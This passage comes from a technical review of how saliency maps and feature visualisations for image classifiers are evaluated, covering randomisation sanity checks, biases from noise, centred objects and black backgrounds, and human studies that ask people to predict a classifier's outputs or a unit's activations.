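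Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is mostly example maps for two methods, with no score over many images, so it does not establish how often guided backpropagation finds the right object. Yang and Kim averaged over many images with pasted objects and found less favourable results: guided backpropagation's maps hardly differed between the object classifier and the scene classifier. Both findings can be true if guided backpropagation responds to the network, but often too weakly to be useful. Yona and Greenfeld do refute the stronger claim that the method is independent of the network. They also acknowledge that their version of the test is easy to pass, so it gives no reason to prefer either method.

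### Noise and the layers that survive

The randomisation test and removal tests also rank methods differently. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced the 30 highest-rated patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better on this test than the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation and LRP do poorly under randomisation. Removal tests have their own biases, and several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP, but the researchers also give two mathematical reasons to distrust rankings from the randomisation test.

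The first is that the test rewards noise. One common measure of similarity between maps, SSIM, compares small patches of the two maps and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor small. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random values each time would therefore get an excellent score. The gradient is noisy in deep networks, so some of its success may come from the noise.

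The second reason is that randomising the top of a network leaves the lower layers intact. If these layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so a faithful map leaves the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as another group of equal size. When the stronger group contributes positively to a randomly weighted unit above, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more, according to the paper's formula. In networks with skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer, randomising that layer may barely change the output, in which case a faithful map should barely change either.

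Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all, but that it should not be used to rank the methods that pass. The same caution applies to the results in *FedXCrop* (2026), a crop-disease detection study that used the test on 40 photographs from four apple classes. The table gives the average rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation. The network's feature layers are numbered from 0, nearest the image, to 18.

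| Part of the network randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and layer 18 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Down to layer 14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Down to layer 10 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Down to layer 6 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because much of its map comes from low-level image structure, independent of what the classifier learned. The first two rows do not establish this, because most of the network still had its trained weights, which the map may have reflected. The last row is the better test of whether the map depends on the image alone, and there the two methods differ by only 0.08.

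The choice of similarity measure can also decide the result. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP by randomising the last three layers of VGG16. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation was about 1.00, and a comparison of their edge directions gave 0.99, so the method appeared insensitive to the network. But SSIM was 0.45 to 0.56. The measures can disagree because rank correlation is unaffected by any change that preserves the ranking of pixel values, while SSIM also depends on the values themselves.

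*Playing the network backward* (2026) still runs the test but drops SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. It uses rank correlation and edge directions instead. This does not solve the noise problem, because the rank correlation of two unrelated noise maps is also about zero.

### Repairing the test

The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes a 2024 fix by Hedström and colleagues, who average the results over noisy copies of each input to stabilise the explanations. Averaging reduces the advantage of noisy methods, but the lower layers still keep their trained weights when only the top of the network is randomised.

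*GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies integrated gradients to models of the Earth's weather and climate rather than to image classifiers. It compares the trained model's maps with those of five random networks, the random networks' maps with one another, and both kinds of map with the input. The trained model's maps resembled the random networks' maps less than the random networks' maps resembled one another. This difference suggests that training changed the maps, which a single correlation between a trained and a random model could not show. The comparisons with the input show whether the maps are largely copies of it.

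An experimenter could adapt this design for image classifiers by using Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs and several random networks. She should also compare the trained network's maps for two slightly noisy copies of the same image. If these maps differ as much as the trained network's map differs from a random network's, noise may explain the difference between the networks' maps. The noise must be weak enough to leave the classifier's output nearly unchanged, since a different output may require a different map. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the classifier mislabel about half of the noisy copies.

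### Objects in the middle

Centred objects also give an advantage to any map that is bright in the middle. This is why always pointing at the centre did almost as well as the gradient in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC. A method that tends to highlight the centre would benefit even if its maps had little to do with the classifier.

Convolutional networks can by themselves make explanation maps brighter in the middle. Without padding around the image, a 3 × 3 filter covers an interior pixel from nine positions but a corner pixel from only one. The gradient at a corner therefore has fewer terms, and each further layer can extend this effect inwards. Maps from a trained and a random network could then both be bright in the middle, which would also make them more similar in a randomisation test.

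One control is to score each map against the dog's outline from a different photograph. Suppose 80% of a method's maps peak on the dog in their own photograph, and 70% still peak inside the outline from another. Only ten percentage points then depend on matching the map to its own image. This control also detects other positions where dogs often appear, such as the lower half of the frame, which a fixed point at the centre would miss.

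For a stronger control, the experimenter can place each photograph in a random quarter of a larger image, fill the other quarters with photographs of other classes, and train the classifier on these images. A map that always peaks in the middle will then peak where the four photographs meet. If a method's advantage over the exchanged maps disappears, the position of the objects probably accounted for much of the original score. Before interpreting the result, the experimenter should check that the classifier is still accurate, because a network trained only on centred objects may fail to recognise them elsewhere.

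### Black backgrounds coded as zero

Some methods multiply each pixel's score by the pixel's value, so if black is coded as zero, they cannot assign importance to a black background. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate the effect of this multiplication by multiplying an image by two unrelated sets of random numbers. The image's structure dominates both products, especially when most of its pixels are zero.

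The effect can be strong. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black and the rest are white, and we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random numbers. If we ignore signs, the black pixels tie for last place in both products, and the products' rank correlation is about 0.98. The expected correlation is zero if we keep the signs. This may explain much of the mixed result for input times gradient and integrated gradients on MNIST, where the background is zero.

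The same multiplication can help a method when the test rewards maps for highlighting the objects. SMERF, the benchmark of letters and boxes, is probably an example. Kim and colleagues describe its background as black pixels with value zero and scale all pixel values to between 0 and 1. Input times gradient and integrated gradients with a black reference must therefore both give the background exactly zero. In an image that contains only the large box, either method puts its entire attribution on the box, whatever the network has learned. A map of random values would put about 2.4% on the box.

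The benchmark's results fit this explanation. The four methods that averaged below 0.5 under the simple rules do not multiply by the pixel value. Input times gradient, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT do, and they did better. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the black background caused the difference, so that conclusion is an inference. They expected the plain background to improve the methods' performance in general, but did not discuss an advantage for methods that multiply by the pixel value.

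Multiplying by the pixel value does not help a method choose between two white objects. If only the small box matters, random values multiplied by the image put an average of 14% (16/116) of their total size on the small box and the rest on the large one. The benchmark's finding that complex rules lower the scores is also fairly reliable, because the simple and complex rules used the same background. The comparison between methods that multiply by the pixel value and methods that do not is much less reliable.

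In a separate test, Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with random noise, which reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it. The noise values ran from 0 to 150 on a scale where white is 255, so the average background pixel was still less than a third as bright as an object. If random values were multiplied by the pixels of an image with only the large box, about 8% of the total magnitude would fall on the box, more than three times its share of the area.

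Changing the value that represents black is a more direct control for input times gradient. Suppose the experimenter recodes black from 0 to −1, keeps white at 1, and adjusts the network's first layer so that every picture produces the same output as before. The gradient with respect to the new values is half the old one. If a pixel's old gradient was g, its product changes from g to g/2 if the pixel is white, and from 0 to −g/2 if it is black. The background can now receive as much attribution as the box, even though the picture and the network's output are the same. If the method's score falls sharply, much of its earlier success came from coding black as 0.

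Recoding does not affect integrated gradients if the reference stays black, because a black pixel still equals the reference. Experimenters can instead reverse the colours, train a new network on black objects against white, and keep the black reference. The objects then receive attributions of exactly zero, even though the classification depends on them. Testing both colour schemes and reporting the scores separately would show how much each method's score depends on the background colour. The comparison should also score a map of random values multiplied by the image, because random values alone lack the advantage of zeros on a black background.

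## Tasks in which people predict the classifier's output

A saliency map can be faithful and still teach a person nothing about the classifier. To measure what people learn from maps, researchers ask them to predict the classifier's output on new photographs. For example, someone who has realised that a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow should expect it to call a husky in the snow a wolf. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used this task in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* to compare six attribution methods on three pairs of classes.

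### Fifteen examples and three tests

In the study by Colin and colleagues, each participant goes through three rounds. In each round, she studies five photographs with the classifier's predictions and saliency maps that explain them, then predicts the classifier's answers for seven new photographs without maps. She can still look at the five examples during the test, so a poor memory should not lower her score. She never sees the true labels, because the task is to predict the classifier's answer whether or not it is right.

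Experimenters hide the maps during the test because a map can reveal the classifier's output. Suppose a method highlights the upper half of the image whenever the classifier detects a bird and the lower half whenever it does not. A person who saw these maps during the test could predict every output without knowing anything about how the classifier recognises birds. When the maps are hidden, the person has to apply a rule learned from the examples.

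Each person sees only one kind of map, or none. If the same people did the task first without maps and then with them, they might improve through practice. Separate groups avoid this problem and let researchers test a new method later on new participants and compare it with the old results.

Any map might make people look at the photographs more carefully, so one group sees a control map that highlights whatever stands out to the human eye, without using the classifier. If the control map helped as much as Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM's benefit could come from this extra attention.

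Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site and analysed the answers of 723, about 30 in each of eight groups per task. They excluded anyone who failed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions, or a question that repeated one of the examples still on the screen. They gave the practice session and quiz before assigning people to groups, so those exclusions should not favour any method. But the results apply to attentive people who have already shown that they can read a saliency map.

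### The utility score

The score compares people who studied with maps to people who studied the same photographs without them:

Utility-K = (accuracy after K examples with maps) / (accuracy after K examples without maps)

In the wolf task, people who had seen five examples with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted the classifier's answer 77.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for people without maps. Utility-5 is the ratio of these accuracies, 77.6 / 55.7 = 1.39. The ratio was 1.29 after 10 examples and 1.34 after 15.

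Colin and colleagues define overall utility as the area under the curve of these ratios. Dividing the average accuracy over the three tests by the average accuracy without maps is simpler and gives values within about 0.01 of the published ones. For Grad-CAM, this is 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34. A utility of 1 means that the maps made no difference. Because the score is a ratio, it can't rise as high on a task that people already do well without maps.

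### Wolves, leaves and foxes

In the first task, the classifier separates wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass. Ribeiro and colleagues used a similar classifier in 2016 and found that explanations helped people notice the bias. Colin and colleagues chose this task partly to check that their procedure could detect a benefit where earlier work had found one.

The second task uses leaves from two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae. Colin and colleagues picked families that people cannot tell apart by leaf shape, so that participants would need the maps to discover subtler features such as the veins or the edge. The task represents cases where the classifier has learned a strategy that a layperson does not know.

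The third task is about understanding errors. It uses kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a pair that the network ResNet-50 often confuses.

If the classifier in the wolf and fox tasks were nearly always right, a person who knew the animals could predict its answers without understanding how it worked. Colin and colleagues therefore chose photographs so that the classifier was right on half of them, which meant that someone who always named the correct animal would match its answers only 50% of the time. In the leaf task, the researchers relied mainly on participants not knowing botany.

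The classifier's answers were also split evenly between the two foxes, so always saying "red fox" would score 50%. When the split is uneven, always giving the same answer can score higher than participants do. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would report a given animal, either a cat or a horse, in each of 14 photographs. Participants who saw saliency maps on similar example photographs were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who saw no maps (p = 0.045). But the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so a person who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%, more than either group's average.

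### A different winner on each task

The table shows the utilities. An asterisk marks a method that was significantly better than no map.

| Maps shown with the examples | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average accuracy) | 1 (61.6%) | 1 (75.2%) | 1 (59.9%) |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
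| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Input times gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

On the wolf task, Grad-CAM clearly helped most (p < 0.001), followed by occlusion (p = 0.01) and SmoothGrad (p = 0.034). On the leaf task, the plain gradient (p = 0.004), SmoothGrad (p = 0.007) and integrated gradients (p = 0.03) helped significantly. No method helped on the fox task, and the eight groups did not differ significantly in an overall test. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method, and it is the only one that helped significantly on two tasks.

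These tests compare each method with showing no map, so they do not show that the gradient is better than Grad-CAM on the leaf task, where average accuracy was 84.8% with the gradient and 82.6% with Grad-CAM. The difference is much larger on the wolf task, where accuracy was 82.5% with Grad-CAM and 65.6% with the gradient.

Colin and colleagues also conclude from the control map that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence is weak. The control map lowered accuracy slightly on the animals but not on the leaves, and they report no test showing that the drops were larger than chance would produce.

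They suggest that the best method differs between the two tasks because some features are coarse and others fine. When the classifier uses a large area such as a snowy background, the gradient tends to show it as scattered dots, and a viewer may not realise that the dots represent one feature. Grad-CAM and occlusion mark whole regions, which suits a background but not the veins of a leaf. SmoothGrad reduces the scatter and keeps the fine detail, which would explain why it helped on both tasks.

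This account fits the wolf results well, but the leaf results less so. Colin and colleagues say that people seemed to need more time to pick up the fine features from the coarse maps. That may be true of occlusion, where accuracy rose from 78.8% in the first test to 86.1% in the second. But with Grad-CAM, people already reached 81.9% in the first test, close to the 83.2% with the gradient.

### Where to look and what to see there

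None of these methods helped on the foxes, and Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons. The first was that the maps were less faithful on this task, but the deletion test, which they used to measure faithfulness, showed no notable difference between the foxes and the other two tasks. Across those other tasks, the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. Insertion and a third measure predicted usefulness no better. Deletion scores therefore do not predict usefulness, but faithfulness may still matter, because the deletion test can give a correct map a poor score.

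The second possible reason was that the maps were too complicated. Colin and colleagues measured each map's complexity by its size as a compressed JPEG file. Simpler maps were more useful on the wolf task, but the fox maps were no more complicated than the others.

They favour the third reason, which is that a map shows the location of a feature but doesn't identify the feature. If it highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still does not know whether the classifier responded to their length, shape or colour. In the wolf task, the location is enough because anyone can see that one background is snow and the other is grass.

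To test this idea, they cut out the patches that each method rated highest and compared those from one class with those from the other using LPIPS, a measure designed to match people's judgements of how similar two images look. Higher values in the table mean that the patches from the two classes look more alike.

| Method | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.304 | 0.334 | 0.378 |
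| Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.411 | 0.388 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.285 | 0.286 | 0.384 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.241 | 0.312 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.410 |
| Input times gradient | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.378 |

The fox patches were the most alike on average. Colin and colleagues infer that attribution maps might stop being useful once this similarity exceeds some threshold. However, a single threshold for all tasks does not fit the data in their table, because integrated gradients scored 0.411 on the leaves, slightly above every fox score, but still helped people significantly.

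The fox task also differed in that Colin and colleagues chose the pair because the network often confused it. Those errors may not follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 examples, in which case even a precise verbal description of the features might not have helped. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a short sentence added to each map, such as "the classifier is responding to the length of the ears". If accuracy rose, the maps' failure to help was probably due to the missing information about the feature.

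The cat and horse study provides some independent support for the idea. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network responded to. With maps, 84% of the features they named were ones a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or outlines, compared with 55% without maps. Yet their predictions improved by less than six percentage points. The maps drew people's attention to parts of the animal, but this was not enough for them to predict how the network would respond to a new photograph. Alqaraawi and colleagues add that a map cannot highlight properties of the whole image, such as its contrast, and may distract people from them.

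### Judging whether a prediction is correct

Some studies ask people to decide whether the classifier is right instead of predicting its output. This is closer to how a doctor might use a classifier, but it measures something else. A person who does not know a bird's species cannot tell whether the classifier's answer is correct, even if a map faithfully shows that the classifier based it on the bird's wing.

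Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran two versions of this task in *HIVE*, with nearly 1,000 participants. In the agreement task, participants see one prediction with its explanation and rate how confident they are that the prediction is correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. The distinction task was meant to reduce this bias towards agreeing. Participants see four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and pick the correct one. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

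If people could see the class names in the distinction task, they could choose "dog" for a photograph of a dog and ignore the maps. Kim, Meister and colleagues therefore hid the names and used bird species that most people do not know, along with ImageNet photographs.

The experimenters also simplified some explanations. One of the four methods, ProtoTree, classifies a bird through a series of up to ten comparisons with parts of training images. Pilot participants found this overwhelming, so the experimenters asked people to make only the last two decisions, which lead to one of four species. Colin and colleagues object that this is unfair to simpler methods, because complexity is a real disadvantage. Their objection is sound if the aim is to rank the methods as people would encounter them in practice, but simplification is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether people can follow a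 method's basic idea.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for sorting the image parts by class and hiding how strongly each one matched, so that participants do not follow the same steps as the classifier. It also argues that fine-grained ratings are unreliable because people differ in how they put numbers on vague ideas. This second objection applies to the agreement task but not to the task of choosing between four predictions.

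### How the mix of photographs changes the result

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, also asked people whether a predicted label was correct. All 320 lay participants saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the network's confidence. Others saw a map from a program that finds the most conspicuous object without using the classifier, and others saw the three training photographs with the predicted label that were most similar to the one shown.

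The difficulty of the task depended on the classes and the network's confidence. Most people recognise many of ImageNet's everyday objects, but few can distinguish 120 breeds of dog. Photographs were easy when the network labelled them correctly with high confidence or wrongly with low confidence, because its confidence then indicated whether the label was correct. They were hard when the network was wrong with high confidence or correct with low confidence. Photographs of medium difficulty were those for which its confidence was neither high nor low.

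They also included photographs with tiny changes designed to fool the network. The table gives the average accuracy on the whole set.

| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object, without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

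On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of map were not significant. On the dog images, people did significantly worse when shown Extremal Perturbation maps or similar photographs than when shown nothing extra.

The low scores on the dogs are partly due to the test's design. For each collection, the full set contained 150 correct predictions and 300 wrong ones, so answering "no" every time would score 67% overall, which no group reached on the dogs. People probably expected a classifier to be right more often than it was in the test, and an explanation that looked convincing would have strengthened that expectation.

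Nguyen and colleagues then left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs in ImageNet, which gave the maps a clearer advantage. Accuracy was about 81% for the network with a simple confidence threshold, 85% for people who saw only the confidence, and 87 to 89% for people who also saw a map. Part of this gain cannot come from information about the classifier, because people who saw the map of the conspicuous object improved too. That map may have helped them find the relevant object. On the dogs, every group did worse than the network alone.

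A balanced set is therefore better for testing whether people can detect errors, while a realistic mix is better for estimating the benefit in ordinary use. The same maps can appear useless on the balanced set but helpful on the realistic mix.

### Finding a planted bias

Experimenters who plant a bias can ask people whether they have found it. *Two4Two* (2021) provides computer-generated figures for this purpose. The classifier is supposed to use the position of a figure's arms, but the figures' designers also made colour and rotation predict the label.

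A bias is useless for testing explanations if everybody notices it without help or if nobody can find it. The designers ran a pilot in which 30 people saw only examples and the classifier's outputs. In this pilot, 43% noticed the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias, which leaves plenty of room for an explanation to help. People also seem to have understood the task, since 83% correctly said that the arms mattered and 83 to 90% correctly rejected two features that did not.

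*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) used these figures to test two kinds of explanation other than saliency maps. One described the classifier in terms of automatically discovered concepts. The other showed counterfactuals, which are altered images that change the classifier's output. Participants had trouble interpreting the concepts and could not identify the relevant features. The counterfactuals did not significantly outperform the simple baseline.

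### Choosing between two models

A developer may want to know which of two models to use. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave this task to people with machine learning experience. Both models were meant to detect buses and trains, but one had learned from wrongly labelled photographs and in effect detected cars, vans and trucks. After seeing 32 examples, participants said which model was more likely to be right about each new photograph.

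In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring a region covering 36% of a photograph would change a model's answer. Some participants saw maps only on the examples, while others also saw them during the test. As a rough upper limit, the experimenters included an "oracle" map, which used simple highlighting rules designed to give away the answer.

| Maps | Choosing the model | Effect of blur |
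|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No group differed significantly from the group without maps after a correction for multiple comparisons. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The percentages are consistent with groups of only six or seven people, and the confidence intervals extend about ten points either way.

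The oracle maps should have made the task easy, but they did not help significantly either. A failure of Grad-CAM on the same task is therefore weak evidence against Grad-CAM, because people may need more training before they can use any map. Participants described the oracle maps in widely different ways even though the rules behind them were simple.

Showing maps during the test did not always help, even though the maps could have leaked the answer. With SmoothGrad, people chose the better model 80% of the time when the maps were hidden and 49% when they were visible. Im and colleagues found that people without maps at the test often compared the new photograph with similar examples, whereas people with maps tended to interpret each map on its own, which may lead them to miss a simple pattern. The groups are too small to be confident of this, but it is another reason not to mix results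 from studies that hide the maps with those from studies that show them.

Im and colleagues deliberately kept the task simple, arguing that maps that don't help here are unlikely to help with more complex models. This does not follow, because people can learn such an obvious difference between the models from the predictions alone, so the maps add little. The maps might be more useful when the difference is harder to see.

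### Estimating accuracy

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), people with degrees in information or communication technology judged how accurate ResNet-50 was on 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, they saw three photographs with saliency maps and estimated the percentage of the class that the network labels correctly. They then said which of six further photographs it would label correctly.

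With Grad-CAM, the estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average. The error was 2.2 points larger with guided backpropagation (p = 0.03) and 3.2 points larger with LIME (p < 0.01). On the individual photographs, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps were wrong 37% of the time. This error rate was significantly lower than with LIME, but not significantly lower than with guided backpropagation.

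These results rank the methods, but they cannot show that any of the maps helped, because Kares and colleagues did not include a group without maps. They also drew the classes at random, without adjusting the difficulty. If the classifier's accuracy was similar for most of the 12 classes, a person could do well by giving the same estimate each time. A group that saw only the photographs would show how well people can do without maps.

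The study is still useful for comparing kinds of evaluation. A researcher who relied on automatic scores would have chosen guided backpropagation, which had the best value on four of seven, including deletion, but did not lead to the best estimates. Questionnaires would have given no reason to choose any method, because participants' trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between them.

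### Reducing the number of classes

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used a network that sorts scenes into 365 classes, such as "bedroom" or "corn field". People cannot keep that many classes in mind, so the researchers showed them explanations for only four and asked which of the four the network had predicted. This raises the score for guessing from 0.3% to 25% and makes a low score more likely to reflect the explanations than the number of options.

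The explanations listed objects with weights, for example a positive weight for "bed" and a negative one for "sofa". Participants ticked the objects they saw, and the total weights indicated a class. This class matched the network's output 64.8% of the time with 8 objects and 63.6% with 32. People who instead saw ten example photographs for each class predicted the output correctly 60.0% of the time. Individual scores varied so much (standard deviations of 22 to 30 points) that these differences mean little.

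The choice of the four classes affects the difficulty as much as their number does. People can tell "bedroom" from "corn field" without an explanation, but they might need one to tell "bedroom" from "hotel room". Two-class tasks have the same problem, as the example of wolves and foxes shows. An experimenter should therefore choose the alternatives by a stated rule, such as taking the classes that the network scores next highest, and run a pilot without explanations to check that people score above chance but not perfectly.

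Ramaswamy and colleagues also used only photographs on which the explanation, applied correctly, gave the network's answer. The task therefore tests only whether people can use the explanation, and it cannot show that an explanation is unfaithful.

Limiting the photographs makes it easier to detect a difference between groups, but the resulting accuracy does not apply to all photographs. Alqaraawi and colleagues reduced 20 classes to two because participants in their pilots became confused when the class kept changing. They also used only photographs with middling scores from the network, since high scores were too easy to predict and low ones almost impossible.

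### Ratings and simulated participants

Researchers still evaluate explanations by asking for people's opinions. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience viewed gradient maps from three differently trained networks. They rated the extent to which each map gave them enough information to understand the decision and how much they trusted the classification. Such ratings are poor evidence that people understand the network, since the HIVE participants also found most explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

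Prediction tasks are more expensive, although Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at only about $50. Replacing the participants with language models is cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models may predict the answer correctly without using the explanation. People who already know the animals in a photograph can do the same, so the controls Colin and colleagues used for people would also be useful for language models. If a language model does equally well with no explanation, or with one that has nothing to do with the classifier, its accuracy is not evidence that the explanation helped.

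## Tasks for images that show what a network responds to

Saliency maps explain a network's individual answers, so it makes sense to test them by asking people to predict those answers. Feature visualisations need a different test because they are supposed to show what a unit is sensitive to in general, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues note in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). A visualisation of a unit that responds to feathers isn't tied to a particular photograph, so an experimenter cannot score it against an outline or ask which decision it explains.

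She can instead ask people to study the visualisation and predict how strongly the unit will respond to new photographs. She gets the ground truth by running each photograph through the network and measuring the unit's activation. She does not need to know why the unit responded, so the baseball-bat problem does not arise. The obvious alternatives to synthesised images are natural exemplars, which take much less work to produce. Synthesised images are worth the extra work only if people learn something from them that they do not learn from the exemplars.

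### Picking the image that activates a unit more

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran what they believe was the first test of this kind on units in the middle of a network. They used GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet, and defined a unit's activation as the average over a whole feature map. In their two-alternative task, participants see nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it as weakly as possible. Two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, appear between the two sets, and participants pick the one they expect to activate the unit strongly.

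The reference images are either photographs or images that Borowski and colleagues synthesised with a popular method published by Olah and others in 2017. The first experiment had ten participants and the second had 23.

| Reference images | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | Not tested |
| Synthesised, nine strong and nine weak | 82% | 72% |
| Natural, nine strong and nine weak | 92% | 91% |
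| Synthesised, one strong | Not tested | 64% |
| Natural, one strong | Not tested | 73% |

The synthesised images clearly helped participants, but the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, helped more. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The score for synthesised images fell by ten points between the experiments while the score for photographs hardly changed, so the photographs' advantage is more certain than its size.

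Neither lack of expertise nor the choice of units explains the synthesised images' weaker results. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who did not (p = 0.44). Scores were slightly higher for units taken mostly from a published selection of particularly interpretable ones than for random units, but the difference was not significant for either kind of reference image.

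A more serious objection is that the reference photographs have an unfair advantage because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural images are the right test because people want explanations of how a network treats natural images. They are right about the purpose, but the advantage means that a participant can predict the activation without knowing its cause. If all nine reference photographs show birds and only one of the two test photographs does, the participant can pick the bird without knowing whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky.

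### Picking the occlusion that matters less

Advocates of feature visualisation claim that it isolates what causes a unit to respond. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs cannot easily show which one the unit responds to, whereas a synthesised image could show an eye alone. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim by altering photographs.

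One task uses two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit of GoogLeNet, each with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels covering part of it. In one copy, the square is where it lowers the activation most. In the other, it is where the activation stays highest. The participant sees both copies and tries to pick the one that activates the unit more, so she has to work out which covered part mattered less. Random guessing is correct 50% of the time.

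Five groups of 50 people were recruited online. One group saw synthesised images as references, one saw photographs, one saw a mixture of the two, and one saw photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The fifth group saw no references. Zimmermann and colleagues also calculated how often simple rules would give the right answer without any information about the unit.

| Basis for the answer | Correct |
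|---|---|
| People without references | 60% |
| People with synthesised images | 67% |
| People with photographs, the mixture or blurred photographs | 66 to 67% |
| Rule: choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose square covers the plainer area | 63% |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthesised images. People did significantly better with any kind of reference image than with none, but no kind was significantly better than another. People without references beat chance because the photograph contains clues. For example, a square over blue sky is unlikely to matter much. With references, people did only about four points better than a rule that ignores the unit. Without that comparison, 67% would look like a gain of 17 points over guessing.

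Inattention probably does not explain the low scores. Two of the researchers took the same tests and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants. Participants also took longer when they had references to study. Their answers agreed with one another more than chance would produce, though not strongly, and agreed most with a rule that keeps the more eye-catching area visible. This suggests that they relied partly on what stood out in the photograph.

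The equal scores do not prove that the different references contain equal information about causes. A 90-pixel square can cover a dog's whole face, and the task then does not test whether the unit needs the face or only the eyes, a distinction that synthesised images are supposed to reveal. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape limit the precision of the intervention. This limit is more plausible because the blurred photographs showed which part of each reference image mattered most, yet helped no more than the other references.

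Scores also varied by unit, and participants tended to do better when the difference between the two squares' effects was large relative to the unit's original activation. On most units they scored close to chance or slightly above it, and on one they scored clearly below it. A study that tested only a few units could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on which ones it used.

### The same task on nine networks

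Both experiments used GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, so their results might not apply to newer networks. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first task on nine networks. These differed in size (from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters), design and number of training images (from about 1 million to 400 million), and included one trained to resist deliberate small changes to its input. They tested 84 randomly chosen units per network, with 30 people judging each unit.

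With natural exemplars (photographs), people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not significant, and people did slightly worse on the two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet. Synthesised images helped less than photographs on every network tested with both. They helped more on the network trained to resist small changes to its input than on its ordinary counterpart, as supporters of such training had predicted, but photographs still helped much more.

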